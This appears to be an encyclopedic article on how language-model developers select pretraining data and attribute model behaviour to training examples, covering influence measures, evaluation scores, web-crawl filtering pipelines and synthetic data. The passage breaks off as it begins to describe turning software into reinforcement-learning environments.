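# Automated selection of training data and attribution of model behaviour to training examples

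## What do data selection and data attribution try to find out?

Data selection means choosing which candidate examples to train a machine learning model on, and in what proportions. Data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a trained model's behaviour. Developers of large language models use automatic methods for both because their datasets hold billions of documents, too many for people to read. Both tasks require estimating how data affects a trained model, before training for selection and afterwards for attribution.

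### How a model learns from text

A language model is a function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that start out random. The training program takes a small batch of text and computes the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one given a probability of 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many thousands of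 times. One full pass over the training set is an epoch.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on web pages, books, code and other general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set, such as instructions paired with good answers. The training data for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes about 4.6 trillion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for the final post-training stages, which include fine-tuning (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

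Loss on the training text is a poor guide to a model's quality, because the model can lower it by memorising the text. Developers therefore measure performance on a validation set, which contains examples the model never trains on. If they also use the validation set to choose training data, they need another untouched set for the final score.

### Selection as an optimisation problem

Selection begins with a candidate pool, meaning all the data a developer could use, and a budget. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, write the problem as

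$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subset P,\ |S| = k} L(S)$$

Here *P* is the pool, *k* is the number of examples the budget allows, and *L(S)* is the loss that a model trained on the subset *S* has on some target tasks, averaged over the randomness of training. The best subset, *S\**, is the one with the lowest *L(S)*. Other measures can replace the loss. For example, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) counts how many test questions the trained model answers correctly.

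Someone has to choose the target tasks, because a subset of the training data that is ideal for arithmetic may be bad for summarising court rulings. Engstrom and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that resemble the model's expected use.

The formula doesn't refer to the quality of individual documents, but most methods evaluate documents one at a time. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak et al., 2024) divides each method into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the numbers to determine which documents to keep and how often to repeat them. The number might be the likelihood that the text comes from Wikipedia. It serves as a proxy for *L(S)* that takes much less compute, but how well it works has to be tested empirically.

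### Attribution as a counterfactual

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, divide an attribution problem into a model behaviour, a unit of training data and a measure of influence. The behaviour has to be a number, for example the loss on a test sentence or the probability of a particular answer. Write it as *f*(θ), with θ for the trained parameters. The influence of an example *z* is then the behaviour with *z* in the training set minus the behaviour without it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, and an otherwise identical training run without one encyclopedia article gives 0.87, that article's influence on the answer is 0.03. (Many papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.)

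Removal is only one of the changes a researcher might have in mind. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate three:

- **Removing** an example: $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, the change when training runs without *z*.
- **Reweighting** it: $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, the rate of change as the weight of *z* in the loss rises slightly above 1.
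- **Replacing** data: $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, the change when a mixture *w* gives way to another mixture *w′*.

For example, suppose a toy model is a single number that minimises the total squared distance to the training points 2, 4 and 9. That number is their mean, 5. Removing the 9 lowers it to 3, a change of −2. The reweighting formula gives a slope of 4/3 for the 9, so extending that slope to removal predicts a change of −4/3, which is a third too small. Replacing the 9 with a 6 instead lowers the mean to 4, a change of −1. In this example, the gap between the slope's prediction and the true effect of removal shrinks as the dataset grows, because each point has a smaller share of the total weight. The effect of a swap depends on the replacement point, whatever the size of the dataset.

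The distinction matters for selection because, under a fixed budget, adding one document means leaving out another. A developer is therefore always replacing documents, while most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing or reweighting them. Matlin and colleagues conclude that an estimate for one kind of change can't be assumed to hold for another. They add that a document that helped to form a skill may be of little use to a model that already has it.

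Randomness complicates all three formulas. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A researcher can ask how an example shifts the results across many possible runs, or how it affected one particular model, given the order in which that model saw its data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise papers for often conflating these two questions. The answers can differ because data seen late in training has a larger influence on the model.

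### Causes, supporting sources and lookalikes

"Attribution" has two meanings in research on language models. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which finds the training sources that led a model to an output, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support what the output states. Corroborating sources need not be in the training data. For example, a lawyer checking a machine-written filing needs the statute that supports it, but an engineer who wants to know why the filing contains a false claim needs the training documents that led the model to make it. Here, "data attribution" always means contributive attribution.

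Text that merely resembles an output is easier to find than either. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, takes a model's response and finds passages in the full training data that match parts of it word for word, in about 4.5 seconds on average. Its developers warn against reading the matches as causes. The warning is sensible because the model may have learned the same phrase from thousands of other documents, in which case deleting the matched one would change nothing.

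In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for the data behind factual answers from models of up to 8 billion parameters. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state the fact. The gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affect the model's answer, which they measured by taking one further training step on each retrieved passage and recording how much the answer's probability changed. Many of the passages with a strong effect never state the fact but reinforce something more general, such as which names are common or what kind of word answers that kind of question.

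Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this on small models and 15 grammatical rules. For each rule, they set aside every sentence that directly exhibits it, then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest estimated influence and retrained the model. Accuracy on the rule fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell further than when they removed the 60,000 sentences closest in vocabulary to the test items.

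Similarity can also mislead in data selection. Engstrom and colleagues found that choosing web text for its similarity to the target task did not reliably beat choosing at random. Even a sound causal estimate can be misread. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that a document may score highly because of a feature that happens to accompany the one under study.

### Units, and why brute force fails

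Most attribution work assigns a score to each document or passage. Deng and colleagues also list single tokens, concepts such as key phrases, groups of examples, and whole sources or domains as possible units. Results for one unit don't translate directly to another. Suppose two documents contain the same rare fact. Each has an influence near zero because the model can still learn the fact from the other, but deleting both erases the fact, so the pair's influence is larger than the sum of the two individual influences.

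The most direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, retraining from scratch and comparing the two models. Scoring all 3.2 billion documents used for OLMo 2 32B this way would take 3.2 billion training runs, and even one pretraining run takes a lot of compute. Selection is harder still, because the number of possible subsets grows much faster than the number of documents. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 documents from 100, and the pool in *DsDm* held some 217 million passages. Removing examples in groups takes fewer runs, but the design of Dai and colleagues still comes to roughly 250 retrained models, each with only 67 million parameters.

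Leave-one-out retraining would be an imperfect standard even with unlimited computing power. The effect of one document among millions is so small that the randomness of training can hide it, and Deng and colleagues cite work in which models trained with and without an example remained indistinguishable even after averaging over several runs. Scores for single examples also miss the combined effect of groups, as with the duplicated fact above. The method works best on simple models with a unique solution, such as logistic regression. Neural networks have many solutions, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions, formulas that estimate influence without retraining, track something other than the leave-one-out effect in these networks.

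### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers therefore more often check attribution methods on large random changes to the training set. Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, had shown that a simple sum can predict a network's output from the list of examples in its training set, with each example adding a fixed amount. On a standard set of small images the predictions for unseen subsets matched the real outputs almost perfectly. Fitting such a sum directly can take tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the idea into a test for cheaper methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It works as follows:

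1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and real outputs, which compares only their rank orders.
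5. Repeat for many test examples and average.

Suppose there are four training examples, and a method gives them the scores A = 5, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −1 for their effect on the probability of a correct answer. Retraining on four subsets gives these invented results:

| Subset | Predicted total | Rank | Probability after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 |
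| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. A perfect ordering would score 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Multiplying every attribution score by ten would leave the result at 0.8, so a high LDS is not evidence that a method estimates the size of an effect correctly.

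The LDS also inherits the assumption that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes a small case in which four subsets produce a useful result, two do not, and the LDS fails to credit a flawless prediction. The same pattern arises if a model needs one document from the pair A, B and one from the pair C, D. The subsets AC, AD, BC and BD succeed, while AB and CD fail. Adding up individual document scores cannot rank all the successes above the failures, because AC and BD together have the same total as AB and CD together.

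Noise also affects the score. Evaluators usually reduce it by training several models on each subset with different random seeds and averaging the results, but the remaining noise pulls the score towards zero. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, used 100 subsets, so five seeds for each would mean 500 training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where *R* is the number of seeds and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. For a small image classifier they put λ at 3.43, so with five seeds a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.77. For two small language models λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method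 would score 0.96 or higher. LDS values from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless they are all corrected for noise. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from a few seeds and subtract it, which lets them reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

Even with these savings, the test remains impractical for the largest models. The biggest language model in the *TRAK* experiments had about 300 million parameters. Chang and colleagues, who worked with an 8-billion-parameter model, judged that checking results by retraining was intractable for full-scale pretraining. They used a single extra training step instead, which measures the effect of adding a passage to a finished model. That can differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of training.

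## How is a web crawl turned into a training set automatically?

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls. A crawl can hold hundreds of trillions of tokens, which developers cut to a few trillion through a series of automatic steps. DataComp-LM (DCLM), from 2024, documents every step and tests alternatives by training models on the results. Later open datasets build on it.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. Their candidate pool covers 2013 to 2022 and holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. They left out later years to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. To compare two versions of a step, they trained identical models on the two resulting datasets and compared the models' average scores on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. They call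 this average CORE.

### Extracting text and applying rules

A crawl stores pages as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions, but these keep much of the clutter. On a sample of 900,000 pages, Common Crawl's text averaged 2,824 tokens per page, compared with 1,329 from resiliparse, an open-source extraction program, and 1,179 from trafilatura, a stricter one. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 on CORE after training on Common Crawl's text, 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse over trafilatura because it ran about eight times faster.

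Next come simple rules, which they copied from an earlier dataset called RefinedWeb. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the DCLM code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens and measured how much each rule keeps when it is the only one in use. (Their wider argument is that with enough compute the unfiltered pool works best.)

- **English filter:** a small classifier estimates whether the page is in English. It keeps 28.2% of tokens.
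- **Repetition filter:** pages go if too many of their lines, paragraphs or word sequences are duplicates of each other. It keeps 45.3%.
- **Stop-word filter:** a page must contain at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with". It keeps 50.4%.

The full set of rules keeps 13%. Three independent filters with these rates would keep only about 6%, so the actual filters must reject many of the same pages. For example, a page in Thai fails both the English filter and the stop-word filter. Much of the text is therefore removed because it isn't in English, and the full set keeps nearly half of the text that passes the English filter.

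Filtering rules can delete a lot of text even when they help. One rule used to build C4, an older dataset, removed every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules one by one in *The FineWeb Datasets*. This rule gave the largest improvement on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it also deleted about 30% of the tokens.

### Removing duplicates

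Websites copy each other, and a crawler visits the same page many times. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies need a cheaper test than comparing every pair of documents. One such test is MinHash. Penedo and colleagues split each document into overlapping five-word sequences, apply 112 hash functions (which turn text into scrambled numbers), and keep the smallest number from each function. The chance that two documents share a given minimum equals the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. The 112 minima form 14 groups of 8, and two documents count as duplicates if all 8 match in any group. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of a match is

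$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This is about 5% for *s* = 0.5, 77% for *s* = 0.75 and over 99.9% for *s* = 0.9. The program then keeps one random document from each cluster of duplicates.

DCLM-Baseline, the final DCLM dataset, instead uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of the text sequences that have already occurred. It never misses a repeated sequence, but it occasionally reports a new one as repeated. The program goes through the documents in order, looks up each 13-token sequence, and deletes any paragraph or whole document in which more than 80% of the sequences are already in the table. Li and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a pipeline with MinHash and was easier to run on very large datasets.

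Deduplication removes a larger share of text when it compares more text at once. In tests for the DCLM-Baseline dataset, it removed 29% of tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion. The dataset itself was split into 100 parts that were deduplicated separately, so many copies survived in different parts. A MinHash pass over the whole dataset would remove another 85% of its documents.

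Removing copies that recur across crawl snapshots might not help. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, from the newest to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost 90% of its text in the joint deduplication. A model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the deleted text after that text had been deduplicated within the snapshot. The remaining 10% contained more adverts and incoherent keyword lists, plausibly because useful pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so deleting the older copies leaves a larger proportion of junk.

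### The quality classifier

The last step is a quality filter built with fastText, a small and fast text classifier. It assigns a learned list of numbers to each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages them over the document and converts the average into a probability that the document is good text. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random pages that had passed the rules. Half of the good examples were instructions with answers from the synthetic dataset OpenHermes 2.5, and the rest were questions and top-rated answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

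| Stage | Tokens left | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 240 trillion | 100% |
| After the rules | about 31 trillion | 13% |
| After deduplication | over 20 trillion | over 8% |
| After the classifier | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |

The second row applies Mohri and colleagues' 13% to the whole pool. The third comes from *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the deduplicated text as its own candidate pool. The top 10% of documents contain more than 10% of the tokens partly because they are longer, averaging about 1,200 tokens each. Mohri and colleagues kept 2.1% of their sample after the full pipeline instead of 1.6%, perhaps because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

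The choice of good examples made a large difference. Developers of earlier models, including GPT-3, had used sources such as Wikipedia and books. With 7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues got a CORE score of 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's mix and 41.0 with their own selection. Keeping 20% of documents instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

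They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much training compute. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the result, because deleting passages that matched MMLU questions did not lower the score of a similar model.

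### Other ways to score a document

Li and colleagues also compared several scorers on the same text with 1.4-billion-parameter models:

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages from heavily linked websites | 26.1 |
| Classifier using a neural network's summary of the text | 27.2 |
| Language model asked to rate each page | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

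**Language models as raters.** In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether a document is well formatted, informative and free of harmful content. The document's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". An 800-million-parameter model trained on text selected this way beat one trained on the full dataset, even when they kept only 10% of the documents. DCLM's comparison used a different rating model and prompt, and found only a small gain. The method also requires running the rating model on every document in the pool.

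To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate only 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Filtering with this classifier reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. QuRating uses a language model to judge several qualities, including writing style and educational value. Meta-rater learns how to combine several such scores into one.

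**Perplexity.** A document's perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss on that document of a language model trained on trusted text. A perplexity filter keeps documents with low values, which are those the model predicts well. Sachdeva and colleagues show that this can favour poor text. Repeated stock phrases and questions without answers can get low perplexities, while a detailed text about an art installation in Manchester got a high one, probably because of its unusual word combinations.

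**Matching a target.** DSIR, introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023), tries to make the selected data resemble a target collection. It counts the words and adjacent word pairs in each document and assigns them to 10,000 numbered buckets. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) gives the example "I love Montreal.", which has three words and two pairs. Both pairs happen to land in the same bucket, so the method can't tell them apart. If $z_j$ is the document's count in bucket *j*, and $\gamma_j$ is that bucket's share of all counts in the target or in the raw crawl, the importance weight is

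$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(z)}{p_{\text{raw}}(z)}, \qquad \log w(x) = \sum_j z_j \log\frac{\gamma_j^{\text{target}}}{\gamma_j^{\text{raw}}}$$

DSIR then draws documents at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A kind of document that makes up a share $p_{\text{raw}}$ of the crawl therefore makes up about $p_{\text{raw}} \times p_{\text{target}}/p_{\text{raw}} = p_{\text{target}}$ of the selection, which is the intended share. Scoring and sampling the Pile, a dataset of about 300 billion tokens, took roughly four and a half hours.

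According to *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), DSIR selects too many short documents because its formula sums log-ratios that are negative on average for crawled text, so longer documents usually get lower weights. Dividing the sum by the number of terms reduces the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compared two similarity-based methods, DSIR and GPT-3's classifier method, with random choice.

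### Two documents, three scores

Suppose document A is a 100-word note on descaling a kettle, and document B is a 1,000-word account of an art installation. One simple model has learned word frequencies from trusted text, and another has learned them from the crawl. The losses below are invented.

| | A: kettle note | B: art installation | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per word, trusted-text model | 3.0 | 4.0 | |
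| Loss per word, crawl model | 2.8 | 3.9 | |
| Perplexity under the trusted-text model | 20 | 55 | A |
| Log-ratio per word | −0.2 | −0.1 | B |
| Log-ratio summed over the document | −20 | −100 | A |

A has the lower perplexity because its words are common. B has the better ratio per word because its vocabulary is almost as likely in trusted text as in the crawl. DSIR sums the ratios, which puts A first again only because it is short. A fastText classifier averages over the document, so its ranking should be closer to the per-word ranking. None of these calculations measures either document's accuracy or usefulness.

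### What does a classifier's "quality" mean?

A common explanation of classifier filtering is that it finds web pages resembling the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly right. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of high-quality (HQ) and low-quality (LQ) documents gives document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x) + p_{\text{LQ}}(x)}$$

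The score depends only on the ratio $p_{\text{HQ}}/p_{\text{LQ}}$, so a document can score highly by being very unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not especially typical of the good examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with five different reference sets. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose. But for every reference set except the ARC-Easy questions, the models' loss when predicting the reference text fell at first and then rose with stricter filtering. With two of the sets, strict filtering could leave this loss higher than no filtering.

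Splitting one reference set into ten parts by classifier score showed why. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring tenth but sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring tenth. The classifier was in effect filtering the reference set too, and the part it scored highly was closer to the benchmark. Models trained on data chosen to imitate the whole reference set, as DSIR aims to do, predicted that set better but had lower benchmark accuracy, unless the reference set was the benchmark itself.

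In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used that set to train a new classifier and kept the top 1% of web text, the resulting model reached 53.8%. Training on more data like the good examples is therefore not always better than using that data to filter again.

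They also proposed a stricter test of quality, in which dataset A is cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A has a lower loss on B than a model trained on B itself. Datasets with fewer word-shuffled documents mostly passed this test against datasets with more of them, but datasets ranked by classifier score did not. The classifier's scores seem to track style and subject matter that suit common benchmarks, which is useful if those benchmarks reflect the model's intended use.

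Human judgement is not an obvious replacement, because Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between a filter's agreement with human labels and its CORE score. They asked 16 AI students and professors to label about 500 documents as good or bad training data, with three people judging each document. Given one document that the majority had labelled good and one labelled bad, the language-model rater would rank them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the fastText filters, but it produced a worse training set.

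### Text that predicts ability

PreSelect, the method in Shum and colleagues' paper, uses benchmark results to define useful text. Its premise is that a document is worth training on if better models also predict it better. Take *N* existing models, ordered from the lowest benchmark score to the highest, and let $C_i$ be model *i*'s loss per character on document *d*. The document's predictive strength is

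$$S(d) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\{C_i > C_j\}$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the stronger model in the pair has the lower loss, and 0 otherwise. Six models form 15 pairs, so a document scores 0.8 if the stronger model has the lower loss in 12 of them.

Shum and colleagues computed this for 900,000 documents with six Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring and 200,000 of the lowest-scoring documents, then used it to select 10% of a larger pool. Results for 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over seven tests, were:

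| Selection method | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1 |
| Perplexity | 30 billion | 29.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 31.1 |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 31.2 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4 |
| Random | 300 billion | 31.3 |

PreSelect with 30 billion tokens beat random selection with 300 billion, which the paper describes as a tenfold saving in compute. But the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers nearly matched the 300-billion-token run, so most of that saving was already available. PreSelect added a further 2.2 points over DCLM. Its lead was 1.3 points for 400-million-parameter models and 1.7 for 3-billion-parameter models.

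The six Llama models are closely related and differ a lot in size, so predictive strength may partly measure which documents benefit from a larger model. These may not be the documents a small model learns most from.

### Why the top-scoring documents are not enough

All the scores above rate each document separately. Suppose a pool has 1,000 health explainers scoring 0.9 and 1,000 repair guides scoring 0.8, and the budget is 1,000 documents. Selecting the highest-scoring documents gives only health explainers, even though the thousandth explainer probably adds less than the first repair guide would.

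Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, found this pattern in real data. High-scoring web documents cluster together when a neural network maps texts by meaning, and FineWeb-Edu leans towards science, health and history. Models trained on such selections improved quickly at first, then gained less and less from further training. Selecting only for diversity gave even worse results. Removing documents with similar meanings from FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, lowered average scores because it discarded good documents along with bad ones.

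Their method, DATAMASK, scores a whole subset *U* of *S* documents at once:

$$f(U) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i \in U} Q(x_i) \;-\; (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{1}{2S^2} \sum_{i \in U}\sum_{j \in U} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

*Q* is the sum of three quality scores: DCLM's, FineWeb-Edu's and one for resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites. The cosine measures how similar two documents are in meaning, and λ, set to 0.5, balances quality against diversity. The search for a good subset works as follows:

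1. Discard the 40–50% of documents with the lowest quality scores.
2. Give each remaining document a number that determines its chance of selection.
3. Draw 128 random subsets and compute *f* for each.
4. Raise the numbers of documents in subsets with above-average *f*, and lower those of documents in below-average subsets.
5. Repeat up to 10,000 times, then draw the final subset.

Fan and colleagues report that this takes 98.9% less time than building the subset one document at a time. Selecting 1.5 trillion tokens from FineWeb still took about 15 hours on 384 GPUs, while training their 1.5-billion-parameter model took about two days. They ran the search on separate batches of a million documents, so it could not account for similarity between documents in different batches.

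The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.1 over 12 tests when trained on the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Mask, compared with 44.9 for unfiltered FineWeb and 47.2 for the best competing dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token scored 52.6 with FineWeb-Mask, 50.7 with unfiltered FineWeb and 52.2 with FineWeb filtered by DCLM's classifier. That 0.4-point lead over the DCLM-filtered data is weak evidence by itself. A separate test gives more direct evidence that diversity helps, since selecting by the three quality scores alone did worse than selecting by quality and diversity together.

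Nait Saada and colleagues likewise advise using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset. They got their best result by keeping only 1% of the web text, but they had enough text to train without repeating any. A developer with a smaller pool or a longer training run may have to repeat text.

### What open datasets use now

Open datasets from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep DCLM's sequence of rules, deduplication and small classifiers. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC, from Nvidia, and the data for OLMo 2 among the projects that build on their work. The largest change is that developers increasingly combine several scores. GneissWeb removes repeated passages and then applies a group of quality filters, and FineWeb-Mask adds the diversity term to its three scores. FineWebPro edits documents as well as selecting them.

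Other projects reuse the older filters or their output. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual collection that includes FineWeb-Edu. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a pipeline that filters Arabic text with rules, then with a fastText quality classifier and a classifier for educational value. Its developers note that large-scale studies of such classifiers remain limited for Arabic, whereas the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters were tested on English text.

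## How do models write training data, and when does it help?

Filters can only select from existing text, and DCLM's pipeline kept 1.6% of its pool. A developer who needs more text can repeat what was kept or use a model to produce new text. Training data that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data.

### Rephrasing web documents

Rephrasing changes a document's wording and format while trying to preserve its content. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a method called WRAP:

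1. Take passages of at most 300 tokens from web pages. Longer passages often lost information in the rewriting.
2. Ask a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each passage in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, clear like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or a series of questions and answers.
3. Train a new model on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. The original text prepares the model for typos and other noise.

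The facts come from the web page, so the rewriting model doesn't need much knowledge of its own. Maini and colleagues report that WRAP made pretraining on C4 about three times faster. Models with about 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight language and reasoning tests when trained with rephrased text, compared with 47.3% when trained on C4 alone.

At Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to trillions of tokens in *Nemotron-CC*. They first sorted web documents with several quality classifiers, then had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite the worst ones in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. For the best documents, they also prompted it for question-answer pairs, condensed passages, textbook-like extracts and lists of facts. A program then deleted incomplete outputs and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". This produced 1.9 trillion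 synthetic tokens.

Su and colleagues tested both uses with 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Rewriting the low-quality documents raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. For the high-quality documents, the baseline repeated the same text eight times, and replacing four of the repetitions with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. They did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate. In the first experiment, the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and they suggest that errors introduced by the rewriting may cause such drops.

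### Writing from a seed

A model can also write new documents from a short starting point, or seed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote textbook chapters about random keywords drawn from a web crawl, with definitions, examples and exercises. The facts in such documents come mostly from the model, so its errors and gaps can carry over into the data.

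The same approach can produce conversations for fine-tuning. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give a model a randomly chosen description of a person and ask it to write that person's message to an assistant. The model continues the conversation for up to three turns and writes two final answers. A larger model compares the two answers, in random order each time, and the majority vote of 32 comparisons decides which is better. The resulting preference data trains a model to favour one kind of answer over another.

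The descriptions of people are meant to add variety. According to *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that more varied instructions help more than more examples do. Seeds can also control difficulty. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a teacher model writes a programming problem from a snippet of code, receives a summary of how a student model performed, and then writes easier or harder versions.

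### Generating answers and checking them

*SERA* (2026) notes that a model trained on a stronger model's answers is largely limited by the stronger model's ability. The best models have no stronger model to learn from, but a model can still learn from its own answers if there is a way to separate the good ones from the bad. The simplest method is to generate many answers to each problem, keep those that a checker accepts, and fine-tune the model on them. The checker might compare a final number with a known solution, or run a program's tests.

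Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability *p*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + 0.01(1-p)}$$

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Model is right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 5% of the time | 50 | 9.5 | 84% |
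| 0.5% of the time | 5 | 9.95 | 33% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last one, two-thirds of the answers in the new training set are wrong. Generating more attempts doesn't help, because correct and wrong answers increase in proportion. To get back to 84% correct answers on the hardest problems, the checker would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers. Checker errors therefore matter most on the hardest problems, where the model also has the most to learn. Rejecting some correct answers is less harmful, because it wastes compute but adds no errors to the data.

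### Turning software into training environments

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and makes the behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. For this a developer needs environments, each consisting of a task, a computer system to work in and a way to calculate the reward. Existing software is a good source because it often comes with tests. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model of the same name, describes this process:

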